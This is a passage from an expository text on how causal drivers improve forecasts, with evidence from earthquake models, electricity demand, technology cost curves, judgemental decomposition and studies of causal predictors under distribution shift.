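| Smoothed map of historical earthquakes | −9.09 |
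| Fault recurrence times with stress transfer between faults | −9.66 |
| Smoothed map of recent, instrumentally recorded earthquakes | −9.78 |

The winning model gave the average earthquake more than twice the probability that the map of historical earthquakes did. This is weak evidence that faults rupture at regular intervals, because another model with recurrence times came thirteenth out of 19. Taroni and colleagues also point out that such a test mainly measures whether a model puts earthquakes in the right places. The test included only 14 earthquakes, ten of them from the Emilia sequence.

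*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* tests 27 next-day models against 597 earthquakes from 2007 to 2018. Only about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, even though they forecast just one day ahead. About two-thirds were consistent with the locations and 95% with the magnitudes.

A smoothed map of past earthquakes, including many small ones, performed best among long-term forecasts for California from 2006 to 2010. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) tested models that combined this map with other forecasts. None was significantly more informative than the map alone, mainly because the method of combining the forecasts was unstable over time. In Italy, a map of recent earthquakes did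 badly because most later earthquakes struck where there had been few before.

The strongest evidence for adding faults to short-term forecasts comes from UCERF3-ETAS, which combines ETAS with a detailed model of California's faults. *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* (Serafini, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found that it beat all the older next-day models in most periods. Serafini (2026) adds that during earthquake swarms UCERF3-ETAS did no better, or did worse, than models that adapt more freely to recent activity. The comparison with the older models somewhat favours UCERF3-ETAS, because it was evaluated retrospectively while they had made their forecasts in advance. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of adding faults from the effect of other improvements.

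### Neural networks

Stockman and colleagues tested five neural networks on Californian earthquakes, and none outperformed ETAS. Neural networks might improve on ETAS if its weakness is its rigid formula, because they can learn a better one from the data. For two of the networks, the researchers simulated each day 10,000 times and checked whether the actual earthquakes fell within the expected range. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days.

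| Share of days passed | ETAS | SMASH (neural) | DSTPP (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of earthquakes, all California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Locations, all California | 92.0% | 68.6% | 88.6% |
| Number of earthquakes, southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| Locations, southern California | 88.3% | 51.1% | 6.1% |

The neural models were competitive with ETAS in quiet periods but did worse after large earthquakes. None of the five used magnitudes, and some used only the last 20 earthquakes, whereas ETAS uses all of them. In this comparison, a little seismological knowledge helped more than flexibility. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) adds such knowledge to a neural network by building in the ETAS terms and the Gutenberg–Richter law.

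A model with a different design has since matched or outperformed established ones. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) presents QuakeGen, which forecasts a whole map of earthquakes at once, much as an image generator produces a picture. Zhu trained it on 2,046 sequences from around the world and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025, giving it the previous month's earthquakes and the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks. It predicted the locations of aftershocks more accurately than the US Geological Survey's operational model at every horizon from three hours to a month. After the magnitude-7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula, it reproduced the long, narrow band of aftershocks, whereas the operational model predicted a broad circle. In southern California, a single QuakeGen model performed as well as versions of ETAS tuned to each area.

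QuakeGen received no stress calculations or fault maps. It improved on the older formulas by making better use of past earthquakes, and Zhu leaves adding physical measurements to later work. Zhu also describes a disappointing earlier attempt to learn from physical drivers. A 2018 neural network used stress changes to forecast aftershock locations better than the classical stress criterion, but other researchers soon matched its accuracy with a two-parameter model.

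### What the mechanism adds to the dates

Physical knowledge helps most where the record of past earthquakes is too short. The last great earthquake on the San Andreas fault southeast of Parkfield was in 1857, so a catalogue that began in 1900 would give a base rate of zero. Bakun and Lindh report that part of the fault slipped about 9 m in 1857 and that the plates move 3.5 cm a year, so they take about 257 years to move that far. Using this as the average time between great earthquakes gives an 11% chance of one in 30 years, rather than zero. This estimate assumes that earthquakes release all the plate motion and that 9 m is a typical slip. Where the fault slipped only 3.5 m, the same calculation gives an average gap of 100 years.

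Erdil's expert without dates could make this kind of estimate for Chile, so lacking the dates is less of a handicap than the example suggests. In well-recorded places the two approaches may agree. The official Californian forecasts, which draw on faults and plate motion, put the chance of a magnitude-6.7 earthquake around Los Angeles within 30 years at 67% in 2007 and 60% in the next version. *Calendar Time Local Earthquake Forecasts from Earthquake Nowcasts* (2025) obtains similar figures with a much simpler method. This suggests that the extra physics makes little difference to the regional total, though the agreement doesn't show that either forecast is right.

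The mechanism also limits how large an earthquake can be, because a large one needs a long fault. By an empirical rule that Zhu uses, a magnitude-7 rupture is about 41 km long and a magnitude-8 rupture about 200 km. An isolated 40 km fault is therefore very unlikely to produce a magnitude-8 earthquake, even if a statistical curve fitted to small earthquakes implies that it could. The limit is less certain where a rupture could jump from one fault to another.

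Earthquakes caused by pumping fluid underground are the clearest case for using a driver. The fluid pushes the two sides of a fault apart, reducing the friction that holds them. In Oklahoma, earthquakes became far more common after companies began injecting large volumes of wastewater, and rarer again after the volumes fell. A forecast based on the earthquake rate before the injection would have been much too low. The stress on Oklahoma's faults was as hard to observe as anywhere else, but the companies knew how much water they were pumping.

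## Drivers that can be known earlier or forecast better than the target

A driver can improve a forecast if the forecaster knows its value in time, as with the wastewater in Oklahoma. Otherwise, the forecaster must be able to predict it better than by assuming its average (Ashley's condition). Some drivers are known in time because they act with a delay or because people set them in advance, and others qualify because they are easier to forecast than the target.

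### Drivers that act with a delay

If a driver takes three months to affect the target, its value today already determines part of the target three months from now. In the earlier worked example, knowing the driver cut the MSE from 25 to 9, and the driver kept 80% of its distance from its average each month. A three-month delay would change the MSE of the best forecast as follows:

| Months ahead | Driver acts at once | Driver acts after three months |
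|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 14.8 |
| 5 | 23.3 | 18.4 |
| 7 | 24.3 | 22.3 |

For the first three months, the ex ante forecast is as good as the ex post one. After that, the forecaster has to predict the driver, and the advantage of using it shrinks.

Seasonal climate forecasts depend on a delay of this kind. Every few years, in an event called El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm. The warm water moves the main areas of tropical rain, which changes winds thousands of kilometres away. Because the ocean loses heat slowly, warmth that buoys and satellites measure in October usually lasts through the winter. Forecasters can therefore say in October that a wet winter is more likely than usual in the southern United States, although they cannot forecast the weather on any particular day in January. Even a strong El Niño does not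 guarantee a wet winter. The El Niño of 2015–16 was one of the strongest on record, but southern California had less rain than average.

A forecaster should check that the target responds to the driver after a delay. *Causal models and predictors* gives the example of a medical helpline, where more calls now mean more emergency patients a few hours later. But in the chapter's advertising data, sales have a correlation of 0.87 with the same month's advertising and 0.00 with the previous month's. Last month's advertising would therefore be useless for forecasting this month's sales, and the firm would need to know its future advertising budget to forecast sales from advertising.

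### Drivers fixed in advance

Children who will start school in four years have already been born. Suppose 1,200 children started school in a town this year, but only 1,000 were born there in the year that supplies the next intake. The no-change forecast is 1,200, but a forecast based on births will be within 50 of the true number if families moving in or out change the size of a year group by at most 5%. The fall in British births after 1964 was a structural break for anyone forecasting births, but schools had several years' notice of it.

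Shops also know their holidays, opening hours and planned prices in advance. Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026), in *$t_0$*, tested how much such knowledge improves forecasts, using t0-alpha, a general-purpose model that can forecast a series it has not been trained on. They forecast daily sales at the Rossmann drugstore chain once from past sales alone and once with the planned promotions, holidays and opening days as well. The extra inputs reduced the quantile loss, an error score for forecasts that give a range of likely values, by 43%. Part of this gain probably comes from days when a shop is closed, since past sales may not reveal an irregular closure.

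Knowing a driver in advance helps little if its effect is small, as with the umbrella shop's street market. In a large set of Walmart sales data, including prices, calendar events and the days when customers receive food stamps changed the loss of weekly and monthly forecasts by less than 2% in either direction. Adding up sales over a week or a month may hide the effect of a single day.

A scheduled promotion can also affect sales on other days. Customers who expect a price cut next week may wait for it, and those who stock up during a promotion buy less afterwards. A forecast adjusted upward only for the promotion days would be too high for the weeks before and after.

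### Temperature and electricity demand

Cold weather increases the demand for electricity because people heat their homes. The present state of the atmosphere can be measured, unlike the stress on a fault, and forecasters can use physical equations to predict the weather from those measurements. Weather forecasts made a day ahead agree closely with one another. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load* (2026), a study of French demand, compares three sources of temperature forecasts and finds that the differences between them have standard deviations of 0.57 to 0.74°C. Agreement does not prove accuracy, so the better test is how much the weather forecasts improve the demand forecasts.

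Ludwig, Arora and Taylor (2022), in *Probabilistic Load Forecasting Using Post-Processed Weather Ensemble Predictions*, ran that test for midday demand in Great Britain. They fitted regressions to data from 2006 to 2016 and forecast every day of 2017 from one to six days ahead. The benchmark used the calendar, the season and demand over the previous four weeks. The other forecasts added either observed or forecast values of temperature, wind and cloud. The table gives the average percentage error. The last column, calculated from the published RMSEs, shows the share of the MSE reduction from actual weather that remains with forecast weather.

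| Days ahead | Actual weather | Forecast weather | No weather | Share of the reduction that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.53% | 5.01% | 6.71% | 82% |
| 2 | 4.54% | 5.17% | 6.75% | 75% |
| 3 | 4.44% | 5.05% | 6.85% | 82% |
| 4 | 4.56% | 5.17% | 6.91% | 81% |
| 5 | 4.50% | 5.13% | 6.89% | 79% |
| 6 | 4.42% | 5.30% | 6.87% | 70% |

Using weather forecasts lowered the MSE by 45% one day ahead and 41% six days ahead. This is strong evidence because the benchmark already accounted for the season, although the test covers only one year and one hour of the day.

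Meteorologists run their weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the resulting forecasts tend to be biased and too similar to one another. Before using these forecasts to predict demand, Ludwig and colleagues corrected them each day by comparing the previous 30 days' forecasts with the actual weather, while keeping combinations of temperature, wind and cloud physically plausible. This reduced the error in the demand forecast from 5.49% to 5.01% one day ahead, but made almost no difference six days ahead.

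Weather forecasts help less at longer horizons. Bloomfield, Brayshaw and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-seasonal forecasts of demand and wind power and solar power generation*, studied forecasts up to six weeks ahead for 28 European countries. They think a forecast of daily demand two or three weeks ahead is unlikely to match the conditions on that day, so they evaluate weekly averages instead. At some of the longer horizons, the weekly forecasts were still more accurate than assuming normal weather for the season, depending on how accuracy was scored. For a single day, most of the benefit probably disappears between one and three weeks ahead. An electricity company can use the weather forecast to decide which power stations to run in a few days, but it has little more than the season to guide it for a day next month.

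These limits can ease over time. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts three to ten days ahead have been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. A driver that fails Ashley's condition today may meet it later, even if its effect on the target stays the same.

### General-purpose models with and without known inputs

The cases so far each concern one target, but *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 forecasting tasks from energy, retail, health and other fields. For 42 of them, the data include other variables that change over time. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues ran two general-purpose models on these 42 tasks with and without the extra variables, and Meyer and colleagues later did the same with t0-alpha.

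The skill score is the percentage by which a model's typical error is smaller than that of a seasonal no-change forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. The final column uses the two scores to show how much the inputs reduced the error.

| Model and tasks | Skill without inputs | Skill with inputs | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, all 42 tasks | 40.9 | 47.0 | 10% |
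| TabPFN-TS, all 42 tasks | 34.1 | 42.5 | 13% |
| t0-alpha, 30 tasks with inputs known in advance | 36.7 | 43.0 | 10% |
| t0-alpha, 12 tasks with only past values of inputs | 32.9 | 35.6 | 4% |

Inputs known in advance helped t0-alpha more than inputs for which only past values were available, as one would expect if few drivers act with a long delay. The comparison is rough because the 30 tasks and the 12 tasks have different targets.

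On 11 of the 30 tasks in the average, t0-alpha forecast worse with the known inputs than without them, by as much as 15% on an electricity series with weather data. The choice of model mattered about as much as the inputs did. Under the benchmark's scoring rules, t0-alpha with its inputs scored 39.7 on the 42 tasks, slightly below Chronos-2 without any known inputs.

Some of the gains depend partly on information that would not have been available at the time of the forecast. The European electricity tasks in fev-bench take their weather from Renewables.ninja, which reconstructs past weather, so the models apparently receive the actual weather of the days they forecast. Meyer and colleagues also supply the actual temperature in a separate test on electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026), which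 forecasts demand for district heating, describes this as assuming a perfect weather forecast and separately tests how sensitive the results are to weather forecasts. If British demand is a guide, real weather forecasts would keep 70 to 80% of the gain over the first six days. The gain is therefore moderately overstated for electricity demand in the coming week, but the overstatement would be much larger for a forecast three weeks ahead.

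The largest gain that Meyer and colleagues highlight came from information available when the forecast was made. To predict German electricity prices one day ahead, they gave the model the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind power, which reduced the loss by 51%. Shifting these forecasts by 16 hours roughly doubled the loss, so the model was using their timing and not just their general level. Because electricity, unlike oil, is expensive to store, a known change in supply can still move tomorrow's price.

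Once a market has set a price for tomorrow, however, the advantage shrinks. In a Texas test by the company Macrocosm, which Meyer and colleagues include, t0-alpha predicted the next day's electricity prices from 21 inputs available at nine in the morning. Its average error was 38% below that of repeating the latest complete day's prices. But when Macrocosm used the forecasts to bet against prices in the day-ahead market, t0-alpha made $15.0 million and the repeated prices made $14.1 million, only 6% less. The day-ahead price probably reflected much of the same weather and demand information. (Macrocosm chose the best trading rule for each forecast afterwards, so neither profit was available to a trader at the time.)

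### Cumulative production and the cost of technology

A driver can be easy to forecast and still add almost nothing. Wright's law relates the cost of a technology to its cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Here a is a constant and w measures how quickly costs fall with experience. The cause is plausible, since people learn to make things more cheaply by making them. Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip, becomes in its general form a rule that uses only time:

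cost = c × exp(−m × years)

Here c is the starting cost and m is the rate at which it falls. Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested these and four other formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law "produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind". *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) also finds Wright's law only slightly better. The errors of the two laws have the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so when one underestimates a cost, the other usually does too.

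Wright's law and Moore's law are so similar in accuracy because production has tended to grow at a steady rate. If cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, it depends only on time, and Wright's law becomes equivalent to Moore's law. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the two are not necessarily incompatible.

Suppose costs fall by 20% with every doubling of cumulative production, which makes w about 0.32, and that production has been growing by 25% a year. Costs then fall by 6.9% a year. A device that costs $100 today will cost $49 in ten years according to both laws, provided production keeps growing at 25%. If the growth rate changes, the forecasts separate:

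| Annual production over the next ten years | Wright's law | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Stops altogether | $100 | $49 |
| Stays at this year's level | $70 | $49 |
| Keeps growing by 25% a year | $49 | $49 |
| Grows by 50% a year | $32 | $49 |

When production has grown steadily, past data give little reason to choose between Moore's law and Wright's law. Wright's law can improve the forecast only if the forecaster has separate information about production, such as evidence that companies are building enough factories to double output. Extrapolating past production growth and putting the result into Wright's law gives the same forecast as Moore's law. A test that supplies actual later production would make Wright's law look more accurate than it would be in a real forecast, just as supplying the actual weather does for a demand forecast.

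### Breaking a judgement into parts

People who forecast by judgement also use drivers, often by asking first whether some cause X will occur and then how likely the outcome Y is in each case. The two cases combine as

P(Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) + P(Y|not X) × P(not X)

P(Y|X) is the probability of Y given that X occurs. It reflects how often Y accompanies X, which may differ from how likely Y would be if someone deliberately caused X.

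Suppose 9 of the umbrella shop's last 50 shipments arrived late, a base rate of 18%. The shopkeeper hears that dock workers may strike, and judges correctly that a shipment has a 90% chance of being late if they do and 10% if they don't. The true chance of a strike is 10%, so the right answer is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

After reading several alarming articles, the shopkeeper puts the chance of a strike at 50%. The calculation then gives

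0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50

Both conditional probabilities are right, but the forecast is almost three times the true probability. The error in P(Y) equals the error in P(X) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional probabilities, here 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. With a numerical driver, the effect b multiplies the error in the driver forecast in the same way. The expected MSE is 0.25 for the shopkeeper's forecast and 0.148 for the base rate.

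Splitting the question helps if the union announces its decision before the shopkeeper has to make the forecast. The shopkeeper then forecasts 90% or 10%, depending on the announcement, and the expected MSE falls to 0.09. The error falls because the announcement gives the shopkeeper information about X that the base rate for late shipments does not contain.

A longer chain has more estimates that could be wrong. If a forecaster multiplies six probabilities and each is 10% too high, the product is 77% too high. If the errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the typical error in the product is only about 25%. But one person's estimates often err in the same direction.

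*How Not To Predict The Future* describes two such cases from Hickman's experience as a forecaster. One was a question about whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of 2022. Hickman listed the ways Xi could lose the post, gave each a small probability and arrived at a 72% chance that Xi would keep it. The crowd on the forecasting platform said 94%, and Xi kept it. People cannot easily tell a probability of 3% from one of 0.3%, but if there are ten independent ways to lose the post, giving each 3% implies a 74% chance of keeping it, while giving each 0.3% implies 97%.

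In the other case, Hickman split the question of whether artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 in two ways. Multiplying the probabilities of six conditions gave 16.1%, while multiplying those of four conditions gave 1.7%. Both splits seemed plausible, but the choice between them changed the answer almost tenfold. Hickman advises trying several splits and averaging the results, with more weight on the splits that make more sense.

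These are anecdotes chosen to show mistakes. Experiments that MacGregor and Armstrong published in 1994 give more balanced evidence on numerical estimates. Breaking a problem into factors improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but otherwise often made the estimates worse. Most people have little idea how many litres of petrol a country uses in a year, for example, but they can make reasonable guesses about the number of cars, the distance each travels and the fuel it burns. Someone who already has a good base rate gains less from this and adds the errors made in estimating each part.

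### Using only the direction of the causes

A forecaster may know the direction of a cause's effect but not its size. In this case, *Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) advises against extrapolating a trend that runs opposite to the expected effect of the causes. If sales have been falling while the market is favourable and the firm is trying hard to sell more, the forecaster should assume no change instead of a further fall. The same advice applies to warehouse stocks, because managers cut them when they get too high and rebuild them when they get too low.

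The rule can be applied without forecasting any driver or estimating its effect. Armstrong and Collopy tested it on series whose recent trend went in the opposite direction to the one the causes would push them. They compared the no-change forecast with Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard method that extends the recent trend. The table shows the median percentage error. The long horizon is six years, or 18 quarters for the navy data.

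| Series with a trend against the causes | Trend, one period ahead | No change, one period ahead | Trend, long horizon | No change, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 economic and demographic series | 8.3 | 6.8 | 19.9 | 11.9 |
| Epidemics in China | 27.7 | 25.0 | 133.0 | 71.8 |
| Product sales | 9.3 | 7.6 | 28.1 | 18.0 |
| US Navy personnel | 4.0 | 3.2 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Further economic and demographic series | 5.5 | 4.4 | 35.6 | 16.2 |

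In the original 20 series, following the rule reduced the error by 18% one year ahead and by 40% six years ahead. The reductions in the other four data sets averaged 17% and 43%. When the trend agreed with the causes, extending it produced about half the error of the no-change forecast.

The 40% figure is less secure than it looks, because when Armstrong and Collopy compared the two methods series by series, the trend forecast had a 10% smaller error six years ahead in the same 20 series. The other four data sets provide better support, since the no-change forecast was more accurate at every horizon in all of them. But most of those forecasts concern navy personnel, and for these the researchers assumed that the causes always opposed the trend. They themselves also judged the causes of the older economic series, years after the events, so hindsight may have helped a little.

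The rule helps less across all forecasts, because most trends do not move opposite to the direction their causes suggest. Only about a fifth of the trends in the economic data did, so the rule would reduce the average error by less than 4% one year ahead and by almost 9% six years ahead. Armstrong and Collopy compare this with the roughly 7% reduction from averaging two extrapolation methods.

They also added the direction of the causes to a larger system that combines four extrapolations, and tested it on 104 series. Using the direction reduced the median error of six-year-ahead forecasts by 14% in the 79 series where the direction was clear. It made the forecasts slightly worse in the other 25, where the researchers disagreed or were unsure about the direction.

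## Changed conditions and deliberate action

A falling barometer is a good predictor of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. The correlation is enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The causes matter when conditions change, or when someone wants to influence the target as well as predict it.

### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose a barometer's needle is low on 20 days out of 100, and a storm follows on 12 of those days and on 4 of the other 80. A forecaster who sees a low needle should put the chance of a storm at 60%, compared with a base rate of 16%. But if a child picks a day at random and forces the needle down, the chance of a storm that day is still 16%.

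In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first probability is P(storm | needle low) and the second is P(storm | do(needle low)), where "do" marks a value that someone has set. Vankadara, Faller and colleagues explain in *Causal Forecasting* (2021) that observing a variable and setting it lead to the same prediction if the variable is not an effect of the target and the two have no common cause. Rain and umbrella sales meet this condition reasonably well, but the barometer and the storm do not because air pressure affects both.

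A forecaster who doesn't know that the child has touched the barometer will still say 60% and be wrong. Moving the barometer can cause the same mistake. Near sea level, air pressure falls by roughly 12 hectopascals for every 100 m of height, so carrying the barometer up a 200 m hill lowers its reading by about 24 hectopascals. On the coast, a drop that large would suggest a severe storm.

### Why a model of causes should survive a change

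A rule based on causes should cope better. If the next ten years are wetter, the umbrella shop will sell more, but each rainy day should still add about 20 sales. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, make the argument precise. If a model includes all the direct causes of a target, the distribution of the target for given values of those causes stays the same when other things change. This property is called invariance, and it depends on several assumptions:

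- The model includes every direct cause. Indirect causes, or only some of the direct ones, may not be enough.
- Nothing acts on the target itself or changes how it responds to its causes.
- The remaining influences on the target have the same distribution everywhere and are unrelated to the causes in the model. This excludes most hidden variables that affect both.

The British furlough scheme broke the second assumption, because the government acted directly on employment.

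Peters and colleagues use invariance mainly to discover causes. They look for sets of variables whose relation to the target stays the same under different conditions, and keep the variables that appear in every such set. In one data set, a gene's activity varied more after experimenters disabled other genes. Once Peters and colleagues accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

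Using only causes has a price, which Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, illustrate with an invented example. The target y has two causes and two effects, like a disease with two risk factors and two symptoms:

y = x₁ + x₂ + e

x₃ = y + noise

x₄ = y + noise

The term e and both noise terms each have a variance of 1. A model that uses only the causes has an MSE of 1, because the causes contain no information about e. The symptoms also reflect e, so a model with all four variables has an MSE of 1/3.

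The forecaster then applies the models to a new population, where both causes are higher by an amount t. The first symptom, x₃, is also higher by t than the disease alone would make it, perhaps because doctors there record it differently. This extra amount raises the prediction of the model with all four variables by t/3, which adds t²/9 to its MSE.

| Size of shift, t | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom x₄ | All four variables |
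|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.11 |

The model with all four variables predicts better than the causes-only model until the shift reaches about 2.4. Even after a large shift, the best model includes a symptom, as long as the symptom's relation to the disease has not changed. A forecaster who misses one of the causes loses the causes-only model's protection against the shift. With x₁ alone, the MSE is 2 + t², where t is the shift, so a shift of 3 gives an MSE of 11.

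The theory guarantees that a model with all the causes has the smallest possible error in the worst case, when other variables may shift by any amount, but another model may have a smaller error for the shift that actually happens.

### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models based on causes predict better in practice. They used 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, such as predicting whether someone has diabetes or is unemployed. Each data set covers several domains (different groups or settings), so Nastl and Hardt could train a model in some and test it in another.

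The researchers sorted the variables in each data set with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They called a variable causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider group, "arguably causal", also included variables that plausibly affect the target or that both affect it and are affected by it. For diabetes, sex and education counted as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it.

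In all 16 tasks, models with all the variables were the most accurate in both the original and the new domains, allowing for statistical error. In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy when they moved to a new domain. They lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where the causal model predicted the most common outcome for nearly everyone and so had little accuracy to lose.

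In all five tasks that had anti-causal variables, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal variables.

### Objections and a second test

Perhaps the domains were too similar. Nastl and Hardt agree that, in theory, causal models have an advantage only after a strong shift, and their simulations confirm this. They say their results are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions seldom hold in data like these. They also name tasks where causal models may do better, such as predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. Patients with asthma, for example, may receive such intensive care in hospital that they die less often than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on hospital records could then predict a lower risk for people with asthma,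 which would be dangerous for patients at home.

The classification of causes is another weak point. For hospital deaths, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 variables as causal, so the causal model almost certainly left out some direct causes. They did check whether misclassifying a single variable would change their findings, and they tried 500 random sets of variables for each task. Almost none beat the full set. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is clearly a cause of the student's answer, but its effect may differ between groups of students.

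Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated the comparison on eight data sets, with the same classification of variables. The table shows average accuracy in new domains:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO (protects the worst-served domain) | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
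| IRM (looks for invariant relations) | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx (evens out errors between domains) | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the gain came from adding the arguably causal variables. Adding the rest made little difference, and made three of the five methods slightly less accurate. The evidence against using only the few certain causes is therefore strong, but the evidence that clearly non-causal variables help is much weaker. Reddy and colleagues also took their classification of the variables from Nastl and Hardt, so their study is not an independent check of it.

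Reddy and colleagues attribute the pattern to hidden common causes that change between domains. A state's economic policy, for example, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the policy differs in another state, the relation between income and food stamps differs too, even though income is a real cause. A variable that reflects the policy can then improve the forecast without being a cause. They show that the relations between variables and targets change between domains, as their explanation implies, but these relations would also change if income had a different effect in each state.

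Some evidence suggests that causal information does help when conditions change. *CAFE* (2026) presents a method that uses estimated causal relations as a loose guide for constructing new variables from existing ones. When the researchers shifted the data but kept the causal mechanisms fixed, the method's performance fell only a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. That test was designed to meet the theory's main condition. In a more realistic test, which moved models from California to Texas and Ohio or from 2014 to 2018, the method kept 91 to 95% of its original performance.

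A forecaster who has a few observations from the new conditions can use them to choose between models. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of observations needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in MSE. In their example, choosing between all four variables and the stable set takes about 40 times as many observations after a shift of 1.3 as after a shift of 3. But with the smaller shift, a wrong choice adds only 0.02 to the MSE.

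### Choosing inputs for hurricane forecasts

Causal methods did better in a study of hurricanes. In *Multidata Causal Discovery for Statistical Hurricane Intensity Forecasting*, Ganesh S., Tam and colleagues (2025) predicted how much the winds of Atlantic storms would strengthen or weaken over the next one to five days. They had 214 candidate inputs, including humidity, temperature and wind at various heights, and set aside 31 storms for the final test.

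The researchers chose inputs with a causal discovery algorithm, which tries to infer causal relations from data. The algorithm drops an input if that input's correlation with the change in wind speed disappears after accounting for other inputs. They compared this method with ranking inputs by simple correlation or by importance in a set of decision trees, and with using all 214 inputs. Linear regressions with the causally selected inputs had the highest median R² on the test storms up to three days ahead, but this advantage disappeared at four and five days.

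The researchers proposed adding six of the inputs that the algorithm selected most consistently to SHIPS, the statistical model that American forecasters use for hurricane intensity. Three passed the usual screening for new inputs: a measure of how wind changes with height, humidity near the surface, and a measure of rotation in the surrounding air. Adding them improved forecasts for 2022 to 2024 at every horizon, using only information available at the time. The improvement was largest five to seven days ahead, and it was statistically significant only at those horizons, at the 90% level. SHIPS uses forecasts of the storm's future surroundings, whereas the earlier regressions used only conditions at the start. This probably explains why the new inputs helped at longer horizons in SHIPS but not in the regressions.

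This result and that of Nastl and Hardt can both be true, because the studies used "causal" in different senses. Nastl and Hardt removed variables that people had no good reason to call causes, even if those variables carried useful information. The hurricane algorithm removed inputs that added no information beyond what the others provided. In *Selecting Robust Features for Machine Learning Applications Using Multidata Causal Discovery*, an earlier study of Pacific storms, Ganesh S., Beucler and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that when all inputs precede the target, causal discovery "effectively reduces to a feature selection algorithm". Such an algorithm would keep a barometer reading, which does not cause storms, if the data contained no better measure of air pressure.

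The two comparisons also differed in the amount of data. Each fold of the hurricane study had about 184 storms for training, and successive readings from one storm are closely related. If these readings were equivalent to 2,000 independent observations, estimating 214 coefficients would add more than 10% to the MSE, while estimating 20 would add about 1%. Dropping redundant inputs therefore helps, whether or not they are causes. The data sets in the other comparison were much larger. Reddy and colleagues drew samples of 40,000 records from each for one calculation.

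The hurricane study also tested a smaller change in conditions, because the new storms came from the same ocean and mostly from the following two years. It is good evidence for removing redundant inputs, but it provides little evidence on whether causal models still predict well after a large change.

### When a decision changes the relation

People can change the conditions by acting on a forecast. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt their behaviour to the policy. This is known as the Lucas critique.

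Suppose the umbrella shop has held surprise sales in a few randomly chosen months, and each sale raised the number of umbrellas sold that month by 80. The shopkeeper concludes that a sale every month would add 960 a year. But once customers know that a sale is coming, they wait for it instead of paying the full price. The random choice of months made 80 a sound causal estimate for surprise sales, but it does not apply to regular sales because the decision to hold them causes a structural break.

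Hendry and Mizon (2001) argue in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* that a model can still be useful for policy after it has forecast badly. For example, a model of taxes and benefits may correctly predict how much a higher tax rate would add to revenue, but forecast total revenue badly because consumer spending has shifted. If the shift is unrelated to tax policy, the forecasting failure does not discredit the model's estimate of the policy's effect.

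Conversely, the best forecast may be useless for policy. Hendry and Mizon imagine a finance minister who receives a purely statistical forecast, dislikes it and announces a major change of policy. The forecasters then report that their forecast has not changed, because their model contains no policy variables.

Their solution is to add the policy model's estimate of the policy's effect to the statistical model's forecast. They base their example on a 1984 British law that let banks pay interest on current accounts. The money people held in cash and current accounts rose by more than 40% in a couple of years. Models that ignored the new interest payments failed badly, but forecasts that assumed growth would continue at its latest rate did not.

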